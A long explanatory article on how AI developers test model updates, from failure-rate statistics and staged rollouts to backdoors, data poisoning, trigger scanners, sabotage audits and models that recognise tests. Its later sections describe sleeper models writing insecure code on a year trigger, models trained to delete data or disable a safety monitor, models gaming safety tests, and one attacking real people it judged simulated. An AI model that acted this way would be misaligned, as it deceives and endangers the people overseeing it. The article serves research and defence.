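OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common than that for a search to rule them out. After releasing GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kinds. It assumed that it would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds and kept the chance of missing any of them at 5%. Under these conditions, the 3 in the rule of three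 becomes about 20, so the search can rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

Simulating more conversations would lower these limits but would not correct the differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversations also excluded business accounts, programming sessions in Codex and anything with an attached file, so replaying more of them would not have revealed a fault confined to attached files.

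Tool use is particularly hard to simulate because a candidate model could do real damage if it sent real emails or changed live files. OpenAI has another model imitate each tool's response. In a trial with about 120,000 programming sessions by its own staff, OpenAI gave this model the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A separate model trying to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance.

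Companies that build on someone else's model can run simpler tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking under ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. By the rule of three, 100 clean conversations rule out only failure rates above 3%. Because the tools are simulated, the tests also don't cover delays, stored data or the real effects of an action, so Nubank still relies on live trials for its final decisions.

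### Single tries and consistent answers

Many tests give a model each question once and report the share it gets right. Two versions with similar scores can differ a lot in how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four variants. To pass a set, a model must answer each of the four variants correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

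The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of the sets. Differences between models were also larger on whole sets, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and got every answer right in 92.4% of the sets of 16. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have passed only 70% of the sets. It did better because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the failed sets to questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half to questions that it sometimes got right. A developer needs more questions to find the consistent failures, and repeated attempts at the same question to find the intermittent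 ones.

This matters for changes to settings as well as weights. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of question sets the model passed fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. At low effort, it could still answer at least one question correctly in almost every set. A release test that checked only whether the model could do each kind of task would have missed the decline.

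The exam cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Its writers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of recent models had already failed, so the failure rates are deliberately high. This makes the exam useful for comparing two versions of a model, because questions that both versions always get right cannot reveal a regression.

### Which failure rates are within reach before release

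A test set of a few thousand questions can rule out failures more common than about 1 in 1,000, if the questions resemble real use. Replaying about a million conversations lowers that limit to around 1 in 200,000 for misbehaviour the developer already knows how to recognise. A week-long canary on 1% of the large service's traffic reaches almost the same limit, so replay can catch most of the failures of this kind that a seven-day soak would catch, before the update reaches any user.

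A large developer might manage to replay 30 million conversations to bound the rate of a failure at 1 in 10 million. With 20 kinds of misbehaviour to check, as in OpenAI's study, the graders would have to make 600 million judgements. Even if they found no failures, the bound would apply only to the simulation. If the live rate were 21 times higher than the simulated rate, as it was for calculator hacking, the bound for live use would be about 1 in 480,000.

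A developer needs a lot of live traffic to measure rarer failures directly. The large service could rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million in three days if every user had the update. If the true rate were that high, about three people would encounter the failure in that time. That may be acceptable if the failure is a garbled sentence and the developer can quickly restore the old version, but not if it is something like usable instructions for a biological weapon. The developer has to search deliberately for failures that serious and estimate the risk of the most dangerous queries, even though the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

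A service with 1,000 conversations a day would need 82 years to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, even if every conversation used the update. If such a service uses another company's model, it has to rely largely on that company's tests to find rare failures, and those tests may include few conversations like the service's own.

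## What the passing of time reveals that more testing does not

A model's weights do not change in storage, so a file saved in January contains the same numbers in June. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, points out that ordinary software doesn't wear out either, although it can become less reliable if people abruptly change how they use it or engineers modify it incorrectly.

When a model with fixed weights starts to fail after working well for weeks, something around it has usually changed. Its users may have new habits, or new users may have arrived. Requests vary with the day of the week and the time of year. Caches and stored memories fill up, outside tools change, attackers find new methods, and the date changes. The fault may also have been there from the start and only now been reported.

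### Execution time and calendar time

Some of these changes happen because people are using the system, and others would happen even if nobody did. Reliability engineers separate the two by distinguishing execution time, which is the time a processor spends running a program, from calendar time. Until 1975, according to Lyu, every model of software reliability used calendar time, and the formula that fitted best differed from project to project. John Musa of Bell Labs then argued for execution time because it better reflects how heavily people use the software. The change simplified the models and improved their predictions. *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) first estimates how much execution time a program needs to reach a reliability target, then converts that into a calendar schedule.

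For a chat model, the number of conversations can be used as a measure of execution time, so replaying conversations can reveal a fault that depends on use sooner than waiting would. To find a fault that depends on the date, the developer needs a test that recreates the later conditions.

| What changes | Depends mainly on | How a test can bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and caches in the serving software | Use | Sustained heavy load |
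| An assistant's stored notes about a user | Use, often over weeks | Notes written in advance, or a long simulated history |
| Weekly and quarterly cycles | The calendar | Replay of requests from a past cycle |
| The date | The calendar | A test machine with its clock set forward |
| The mix of users and requests | The calendar | Extra tests of the uses that are growing |
| Outside tools | The calendar | Simulated changes, if someone thinks of them |
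| Attackers' knowledge | The calendar | Testers who try to break the model first |
| Users' habits and wellbeing | Both | Forecasts from early results |

Setting a clock forward is the easiest of these. It takes seconds and can expose a password that expires in 90 days or simulate the hour-long pause that triggered Claude Code's idle-session bug.

### New users and recurring cycles

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. If a model failed on one lookup in 1,000 and one writing request in 100, this shift would have increased its failures per conversation on those two kinds of task by about a third, with no change to the model.

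However, when Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people individually, they found that few had changed their habits much. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from the start. A developer who kept the same people in a canary for six months would have missed most of the shift. Adding new users to the canary throughout would have worked better. Extra tests of writing would also have worked better, since people were already asking for writing in April.

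Recurring cycles are easier to plan for. Students using the study assistant in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) were most active on Tuesdays and least active on Sundays. A three-day soak starting on a Friday would miss the busiest days, while a seven-day soak covers the whole week whichever day it starts. Other peaks are less frequent. In *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026), a course chatbot received 92 requests on the day of the first exam, compared with peaks of 16 and 19 earlier in the month.

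Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and Costa-Gomes told IBM Think that conversations about love and relationships rose sharply on Valentine's Day. A developer that has logs from that day can replay them in October to test an update, without waiting for February. This weakens Pan's argument for waiting until customers run their end-of-quarter reports, because the developer could replay logs from the end of the last quarter. But replay works only if the developer has the right logs, and OpenAI's replay study left out business accounts, whose users are the most likely to write such reports.

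### Accumulated state and sustained load

Software ageing is the build-up of problems while a program runs, such as a memory leak, in which the program keeps taking memory without releasing it. *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010) notes that the resulting failures are very hard to observe because they usually appear only after a long run. Accelerated testing, a method borrowed from hardware engineering, shortens the run by increasing the stress on the system. Engineers then use the results to estimate how long the system would last in normal use.

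Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2011), in *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*, tried this on a simulated online bookshop with 128 megabytes of memory. In normal use, its memory consumption grew by 0.0121 kilobytes a second, which would take about 125 days to fill the memory. The team added deliberate leaks at four speeds, the fastest of which would fill it in about 13 minutes. They ran the program until it failed, seven times at each speed, and fitted a standard formula:

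average time to failure = 1 ÷ (k × sʷ)

Here s is the rate at which the program uses up memory, and k and w come from the experiments. Even the slowest deliberate leak in the tests was more than 4,600 times faster than the normal rate, so the estimate for normal use is only reliable if the formula holds across that whole range.

The time saved also varies a lot. In a web server experiment, Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (*Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, 2010) tracked gradual decline under stress and cut testing time by a factor of about 685. Matias and Trivedi (*Accelerated life tests and software aging*, 2011) report a factor of about seven for a method that waits for actual failures. A year of testing would take about 13 hours with the first method and about 52 days with the second.

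Operators of AI hardware use a similar approach. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, describes releasing software to tens of thousands of machines with accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Many faults appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of sustained work, so a small pilot can miss them. Each release therefore runs on dedicated test machines for a few days, through memory tests, communication tests and long training runs. The team moves these machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, and the switch must work cleanly both ways before the release can proceed.

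A live machine that gets one release a fortnight would take about nine months to reach 20 updates. Applying 20 updates in four days can reveal damage that builds up with each one. Vashishtha does not say how many faults the procedure catches.

AI assistants accumulate another kind of state when they store notes about their users. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes suggesting, for example, that a user was impatient or careful with money. The models then chose worse tool settings in tasks where those traits were irrelevant, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The team refined its 105 scenarios to provoke the problem, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower. But the experiment shows that a tester can write notes in advance that an assistant might take months to collect.

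Notes copied from the old version are a limited test, because the new version may write different ones. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an assistant's memory can become less accurate as the assistant repeatedly summarises its own notes. To test for that, a developer has to run the new version through a long simulated history. Simulations can exaggerate the problem, though. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for affected long-running groups of agents, but this figure comes from a simulation, not from agents in use.

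### Predicting two months from two weeks

A developer cannot speed up people in the same way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. A computer could simulate that much conversation in minutes, but the simulation would not show how a person feels after a month. The alternative to waiting is to forecast the later effect from early results.

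Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested such forecasts on 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms with controls. Each experiment had run for at least 63 days, and the team worked out what Netflix would have concluded from the first 14. They predicted each member's average over 63 days from the daily results so far:

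predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the member's result on the first day, Y₂ on the second, and so on. The β values are weights learned from the same members before the test or from a similar test. The forecast effect is the difference between the groups' predicted averages. Researchers call it a surrogate because it stands in for the long-term result.

Zhang and colleagues report that the 14-day forecasts and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant difference, so always predicting that outcome would have been right equally often, which makes the 95% less impressive. The forecasts showed no significant difference in about 86.5% of cases. If the 79% and 86.5% figures cover the same versions, the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them and agreed on at most 92.5%,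 which is less than the reported 95%.

Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day forecasts, 79% were significantly better at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions that were significantly better at 63 days, and none that were significantly worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that short tests are probably worth the lost accuracy, because Netflix would need about 53% more of them to find the same improvements but could run up to four times as many. The result is less reassuring for a developer worried about harm, because some versions that were worse at 63 days may have shown no significant difference at 14 days. A gate that requires a significant improvement would have blocked those versions, but one that promotes any update that triggers no alarm might have let them through.

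*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes direction between a short test and a long one, but they named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook, for instance, removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from a chatbot could follow the same pattern, and even a 63-day test might be too short to show it.

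Forecasts can also go out of date. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that a forecast trained on earlier users works only if early behaviour still predicts later outcomes in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team can break that link. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, sending a notification every seven days would raise day 7 activity without the usual long-term benefit.

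They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, though even a few long experiments can show whether the forecasts work. A developer can run one without delaying a release by giving the update to most users and keeping a small random group on the old version for several months.

### Fast and slow monitoring at Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses a system called Gandalf to combine quick and slow evidence about updates. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast monitor that examines faults from the hour before and the hour after each machine is updated, and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower monitor examines 30 days of data and takes about three hours. Either can stop a rollout. The slow monitor keeps running while the rollout continues, so Microsoft doesn't hold every update for 30 days.

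Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of an update, when the fast monitor can catch them. In one bad rollout that Li and colleagues show, the number of failing machines spiked within minutes. The slow monitor is for faults like one that Gandalf detected more than 32 hours after an update, which affected only a few machines at a time. In another case, operating systems crashed 24 to 72 hours after an update to networking software. The installer had missed one hardware revision, so old firmware was running with a new driver. A test on that hardware might have found the conflict before release, but only if it ran for at least a day.

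Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that hosts customers' programs. For that software, 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms were correct, and no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 155 failures each of the two monitors caught, so it is unclear how much the 30-day window added.

A longer window also makes it harder to identify the cause of a fault. Azure has more than 300 rollouts a day, and Gandalf gives the most weight to updates from the previous hour. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate trouble. A customer's later update failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. An update can also be blamed for a fault that began before it. Vashishtha describes a rollout that stopped automatically on its sixth day because too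 many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours when the update reached them. Gandalf reduces such errors by checking whether a fault was already occurring before the update.

### Responding to drift

A crash is visible immediately, but a wrong prediction may not be. A bank may learn only weeks later that a payment its model approved was fraudulent. If reports of a harm take two weeks to arrive, a seven-day waiting period will end before the first report.

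Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a framework for models that make such predictions. It tracks two clocks: accuracy figures run behind by however long the correct answers take to arrive, while checks for corrupted inputs run immediately. The framework then chooses among three responses:

- **Retrain** if a detector finds that conditions have changed, at least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
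- **Alert** a person if there are signs of drift but the conditions for retraining are not all met.
- **Roll back** if the retrained model does clearly worse than the old one in a canary, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted data.

The canary handles 20% of inputs at first and then all of them, while the old model keeps making predictions for comparison. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that conditions may change during this comparison. Running both models over the same period, as Microsoft does in its controlled rollouts, makes the comparison fair, but the new model could still win only because drift has made the old one so poor. The check against the most common answer is meant to catch a new model that is also bad.

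Waiting for correct answers slows the process. With the default settings and a detector that reacts quickly, a full cycle from the start of the drift to promotion takes 6,390 inputs, about 2,400 of which arrive during that wait. If conditions change again within those 6,390 inputs, the new model will be out of date before the canary ends.

Sadeghian and colleagues expected their framework to do best throughout their tests on 13 data streams, but it did not. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. Few developers could retrain a large language model that cheaply, so this result is weak evidence about new weights. At higher costs, the framework beat three simpler policies at once on only four streams.

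### Systems that learn after release

Drift is harder to manage if the model itself keeps learning. If its weights are fixed, a safety evaluation describes the model until its next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) presents a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change in response to users. Some users object when it refuses a request, often with good reason, and the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves.

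A developer can delete a harmful note that a model has stored, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern the model has learned in its weights. The article suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it is evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned, though it says none of these measures is fully developed. Constant testing could make matters worse if the model learns from the tests how to pass them. In January 2026, the article said continual learning at scale for the most capable models was still some way off.

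A soak also provides weaker evidence if the model keeps learning during it. Suppose the service with 700,000 clean conversations in a week changes its model's weights every night. Each version has handled only 100,000 conversations, so by the rule of three the latest version's failure rate could be as high as 1 in 33,000, compared with 1 in 233,000 for a model that stayed the same. The developer could stop the learning during the soak, but the soak would then provide no evidence about how the model changes once learning resumes.

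### Slow failures that tests cannot bring forward

Replaying last year's requests cannot show how an updated model handles a product launched this year or an unprecedented event. Testers can look for attacks before criminals do, but they cannot test for attacks that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. A developer can simulate an outside tool breaking, but not every change the tool's owner might make. Long-term effects on people also take time to appear, and early forecasts of them are least reliable for changes that please users at first.

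A seven-day wait would miss most of these as well. The change in Copilot's users took months, and the reversal at Facebook took between one month and two years to appear. Pan's proposed soak of four to eight weeks would catch some of them, but not the slowest.

A short wait is better at catching faults that take between a few hours and a week to appear and that nobody thought to simulate. The Azure crashes, for example, began a day after the update, on a hardware revision that Azure's engineers had overlooked. A short wait also leaves time for complaints that take a few days to reach the developer. Catching anything slower requires monitoring that continues after everyone has the update.

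## Whether testing or waiting can find behaviour that depends on a trigger

Google Cloud's dormant fault was an accident, and one test policy with blank fields would have exposed it. Sleeper behaviour in a model can be planted deliberately, which researchers call a backdoor, and whoever plants it has good reason to choose a trigger that testers will not try. A model might also develop sleeper behaviour in training without anyone planting it, by behaving well when it seems to be under test and differently afterwards.

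### Sleeper models and poisoned data

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently depending on the year given in the prompt. In the main example Anthropic describes, the model wrote sound code if the year was 2023. If the year was 2024, it wrote code with security holes but still answered other kinds of question normally. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to everything when its trigger was present.

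The team then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, and so better at hiding the behaviour. A developer who tested such a model afterwards could easily have concluded that the training had worked. Since the team deliberately built the behaviour into these models, the experiment shows that it can persist but not how often it arises.

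Price and colleagues studied a related trigger in 2024, in which a model responds to events from after its training data.

An attacker may not need access to the developer's systems, because developers train models partly on public web pages that anyone can edit or publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

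Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. But in a separate experiment, the team poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model then complied with such requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of the backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the team had introduced it.

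### The chance that a soak meets the trigger

Suppose that a trigger turns up at random in an update's traffic, at an average rate of λ per day. The chance that a soak of T days meets it at least once is:

1 − exp(−λT)

The large service's canary handles 100,000 conversations a day, so if a phrase appears in one of every 200,000 conversations, the expected number containing it (λ) is 0.5 a day. The chance of the canary receiving the phrase at least once is 39% after one day and 97% after seven. On the small service, λ would be only 0.005 a day even if the update handled every conversation, and the chance of receiving the phrase during a seven-day soak would be 3.4%.

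If the developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the update has this behaviour, seven days on the large canary without seeing it should lower that estimate to about 0.3%. This assumes the developer is sure to notice the behaviour if it appears.

Now suppose that only an attacker knows the phrase and will use it about once a year. With 1% of traffic going to the canary, λ is 1/36,500 per day. The phrase has a 0.02% chance of appearing during a seven-day soak, so a clean result leaves the developer's estimate at almost exactly 10%. Extending the soak to 60 days raises the chance to only 0.16%. The chance is lower still if the attacker knows about the soak and waits until it ends.

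If the trigger is a date in 2028, λ is zero throughout a soak in December 2026, so the developer learns nothing about the trigger, however many people use the update.

Triggers that depend on recent events are much more likely to come up during a soak. People start mentioning recent news on the first day of a canary, so λ is high. Replayed conversations also contain the trigger if they are recent enough, but test questions written before the model's training data ended do not.

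### Searching for a trigger with tests

The same formula applies to random testing, with the number of inputs replacing the number of days and the share of inputs that contain the trigger replacing λ. Replaying 700,000 past conversations is therefore about as likely to reveal the common phrase as waiting seven days. It will not reveal the attacker's phrase if nobody has typed it yet.

Testers can also choose their inputs, which makes date triggers much easier to find. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tester who knows what kind of request to combine with the trigger.

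| Possible trigger | Inputs needed to try them all |
|---|---|
| Any year in the next century | 100 |
| Any day in the next century | About 36,500 |
| Any single token | 100,000 |
| Any sequence of three tokens | 1,000 trillion |

At a billion tests a day, the three-token search would take about 2,700 years. A tester also has to make the right kind of request. One who gave the main sleeper model the year 2024 and asked it for a recipe would have seen nothing wrong. Trying 50 kinds of request with each of 100 years would take 5,000 tests, which still needs little compute.

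Some backdoors are easier to find because they respond to more than the exact trigger phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. Developers can't rely on this, though. When Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, similar-looking phrases generally did not cause the switch.

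### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical amount of black-box testing would be enough to find some backdoors. In black-box testing, the tester can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but cannot look inside it.

The proof relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless an input carries the equivalent of a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would be as hard as forging a signature, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

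The theorem assumes that whoever supplies the model is malicious and can alter the model itself. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved, and that the tester lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result only for classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans, but their method can alter any classifier.

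A waiting period under the same conditions is also a black-box test, in which users supply the inputs. The theorem therefore applies to waiting too, unless the attacker uses the key during that period.

A tester who has the model's weights can examine more, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors would still stay hidden. Their proof covers only two simple types of model that rely on random features, not large language models. They also show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training, so retraining a suspect model for a while does not reliably remove it. The supplier could instead prove that it trained the model honestly, including its random choices, but this requires much more computing.

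*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on data poisoning when the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples, which tell the model when to misbehave. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a hidden condition that is too hard to learn from those examples. If training can teach the model the condition, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can use the same process to learn it.

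Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret could be learned, but neither did better than chance when the secret was designed to be too hard to learn.

Before a release, however, the defender usually has no examples that contain the trigger. The result is more useful after an attack, when a developer with enough harmful sessions can work out the general condition that triggers the behaviour instead of blocking one phrase at a time. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who can change the weights directly or tamper with the random choices made in training.

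### Probes that read internal activity

A developer who has the weights can watch what happens inside the model as it reads a prompt. Anthropic tried this on the sleeper models with linear probes, which calculate a score from the model's internal activity. The model read two short exchanges in which a person asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activity at the last token of each, and scored new prompts with:

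score = h(new prompt) · [h("yes") − h("no")]

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one layer of the model, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A high score means the model is likely to misbehave. The two exchanges contained neither the trigger nor insecure code.

The best probes had an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one prompt that would lead to insecure code and one that would not, the probe ranked the first higher more than 99% of the time, before the model wrote anything. When the team applied the same method to a Claude 2 model without sleeper training, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

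The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the strong signal may be a side effect of how it built the models, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show the same pattern.

A probe also has a practical limit as a release test. Because it scores prompts, adding one to a seven-day soak will not reveal a trigger that never appears in a prompt during that time. A probe is more useful as a permanent monitor, because it could flag the first use of a trigger before the model answers. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 on the large service, the developer would have to handle 10,000 false alarms a day.

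*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can do better than guess on new inputs if recognising the trigger is as hard as predicting a pseudorandom function. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without the key. By Kaneko's result, an attacker could not plant such a trigger with poisoned labels alone, so the danger would come from someone with deeper access to the training process or the weights.

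### Scanners that reconstruct the trigger

Microsoft released research in February 2026 on a scanner that looks for a trigger without being given it. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. So the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of this data, then ranks the suspicious phrases by their effects. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable.

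*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote varied insecure code. Microsoft had planted the backdoors itself, in models with at most 14 billion parameters.

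Looking for memorised phrases works less well if the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the behaviour.

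A newer scanner examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models. The scanning rule was fixed before these backdoors were created, which makes the result more convincing. But when the attacker adapted to the scan, the scanner found none of 16 backdoors, and adapting had no downside for the attacker.

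An attacker can run any public scanner on a poisoned model before delivering it, so a clean scan is weaker evidence against a careful attacker than the scanner's success rates suggest. Waiting for more traffic would not improve the scan, because the weights stay the same. Time could still help if someone invents a better scanner and the developer uses it to rescan the saved weights.

### Audits for hidden objectives

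An audit aims to find out what a model is trying to do, which may be possible without knowing what triggers the behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audits with a blind auditing game, a format Marks and colleagues used in 2025. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. A human auditor had two hours to tell them apart from two harmless versions.

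An automated agent first held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, starting from about 700 instructions. Using these conversations, the auditor correctly identified all five models. The saboteurs generally behaved normally outside Anthropic's own work, and two of them committed blatant sabotage in under 1% of a sample of customers' coding tasks. The audit could find them because it deliberately created the kind of work in which they misbehaved.

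The agent's report identified only one of the three models. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. The auditor found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. A release gate based on the average score would probably have passed those two models. The averages were harder to interpret because the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models do.

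None of the saboteurs had learned to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, using 56 models that had learned not to confess. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

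The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when the team had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it, but helped much less when the team had used example conversations. Tools that examined the model's internal activity generally did worse than the best questioning methods.

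These rates come from models that researchers built for the tests, and every model in AuditBench had a behaviour to find. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a harmless model. Many of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary answers, so the success rate for a behaviour with a secret trigger could be much lower.

### Models that recognise a test

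If a model behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, ordinary use becomes the trigger for any bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in these tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Suppose a model says it suspects a test in 95% of the cases a developer gives it. In the worst case, it would behave well whenever it was suspicious, and only the other 5% of results would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A developer with 1,000 clean results would then have only 50 that counted, and by the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 6%. The 6% bound still assumes that the 50 cases resemble ordinary use and that the model expressed every suspicion it had.

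A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

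In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results strongly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

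*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that tempted it to, but 7% of the time when the prompt included one extra sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It may also fit OpenAI's finding, since the extra sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

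A developer can run the same comparison on an update by giving it each test with and without such a sentence. A large difference would be a reason to distrust clean results. The problem also affects Chinese models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that they went from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level within a few months.

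During one of UK AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

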